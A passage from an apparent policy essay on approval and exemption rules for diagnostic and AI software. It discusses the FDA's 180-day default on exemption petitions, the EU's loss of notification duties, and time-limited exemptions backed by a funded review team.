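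Approval is also hard to remove, as Europe's four decades of notification show. Political inertia can favour either side because it protects whatever happens when nobody acts, and legislators can choose that default. American device law sets a risky one by treating a petition for exemption as granted if the FDA does not answer it within 180 days. The agency rejected Harrison.ai's petition with less than three weeks to spare. Had it missed the deadline, four types of diagnostic software could have escaped review without any official deciding that this was safe.

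If an exemption has an expiry date, the approval requirement returns by default unless the authority renews the exemption. This works only if the statute keeps the duty to obtain approval and a separate regulation under it grants the exemption. The EU kept no such duty in 2004, so the Commission could not bring notification back without new legislation. Under the sample exemption, a company that wants to stay exempt must persuade the authority every 18 months, using public audit results.

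Renewal can still become a habit, as it did for the shipping exemption, and letting the exemption lapse can become impossible in practice. If the authority has no reviewers left when the exemption ends, hundreds of updates will wait in a queue, some with urgent repairs, and ministers will extend the exemption to clear it. The law should therefore fund a small review team for as long as the exemption lasts. The team would have enough to do in the meantime, since new models would still need approval.
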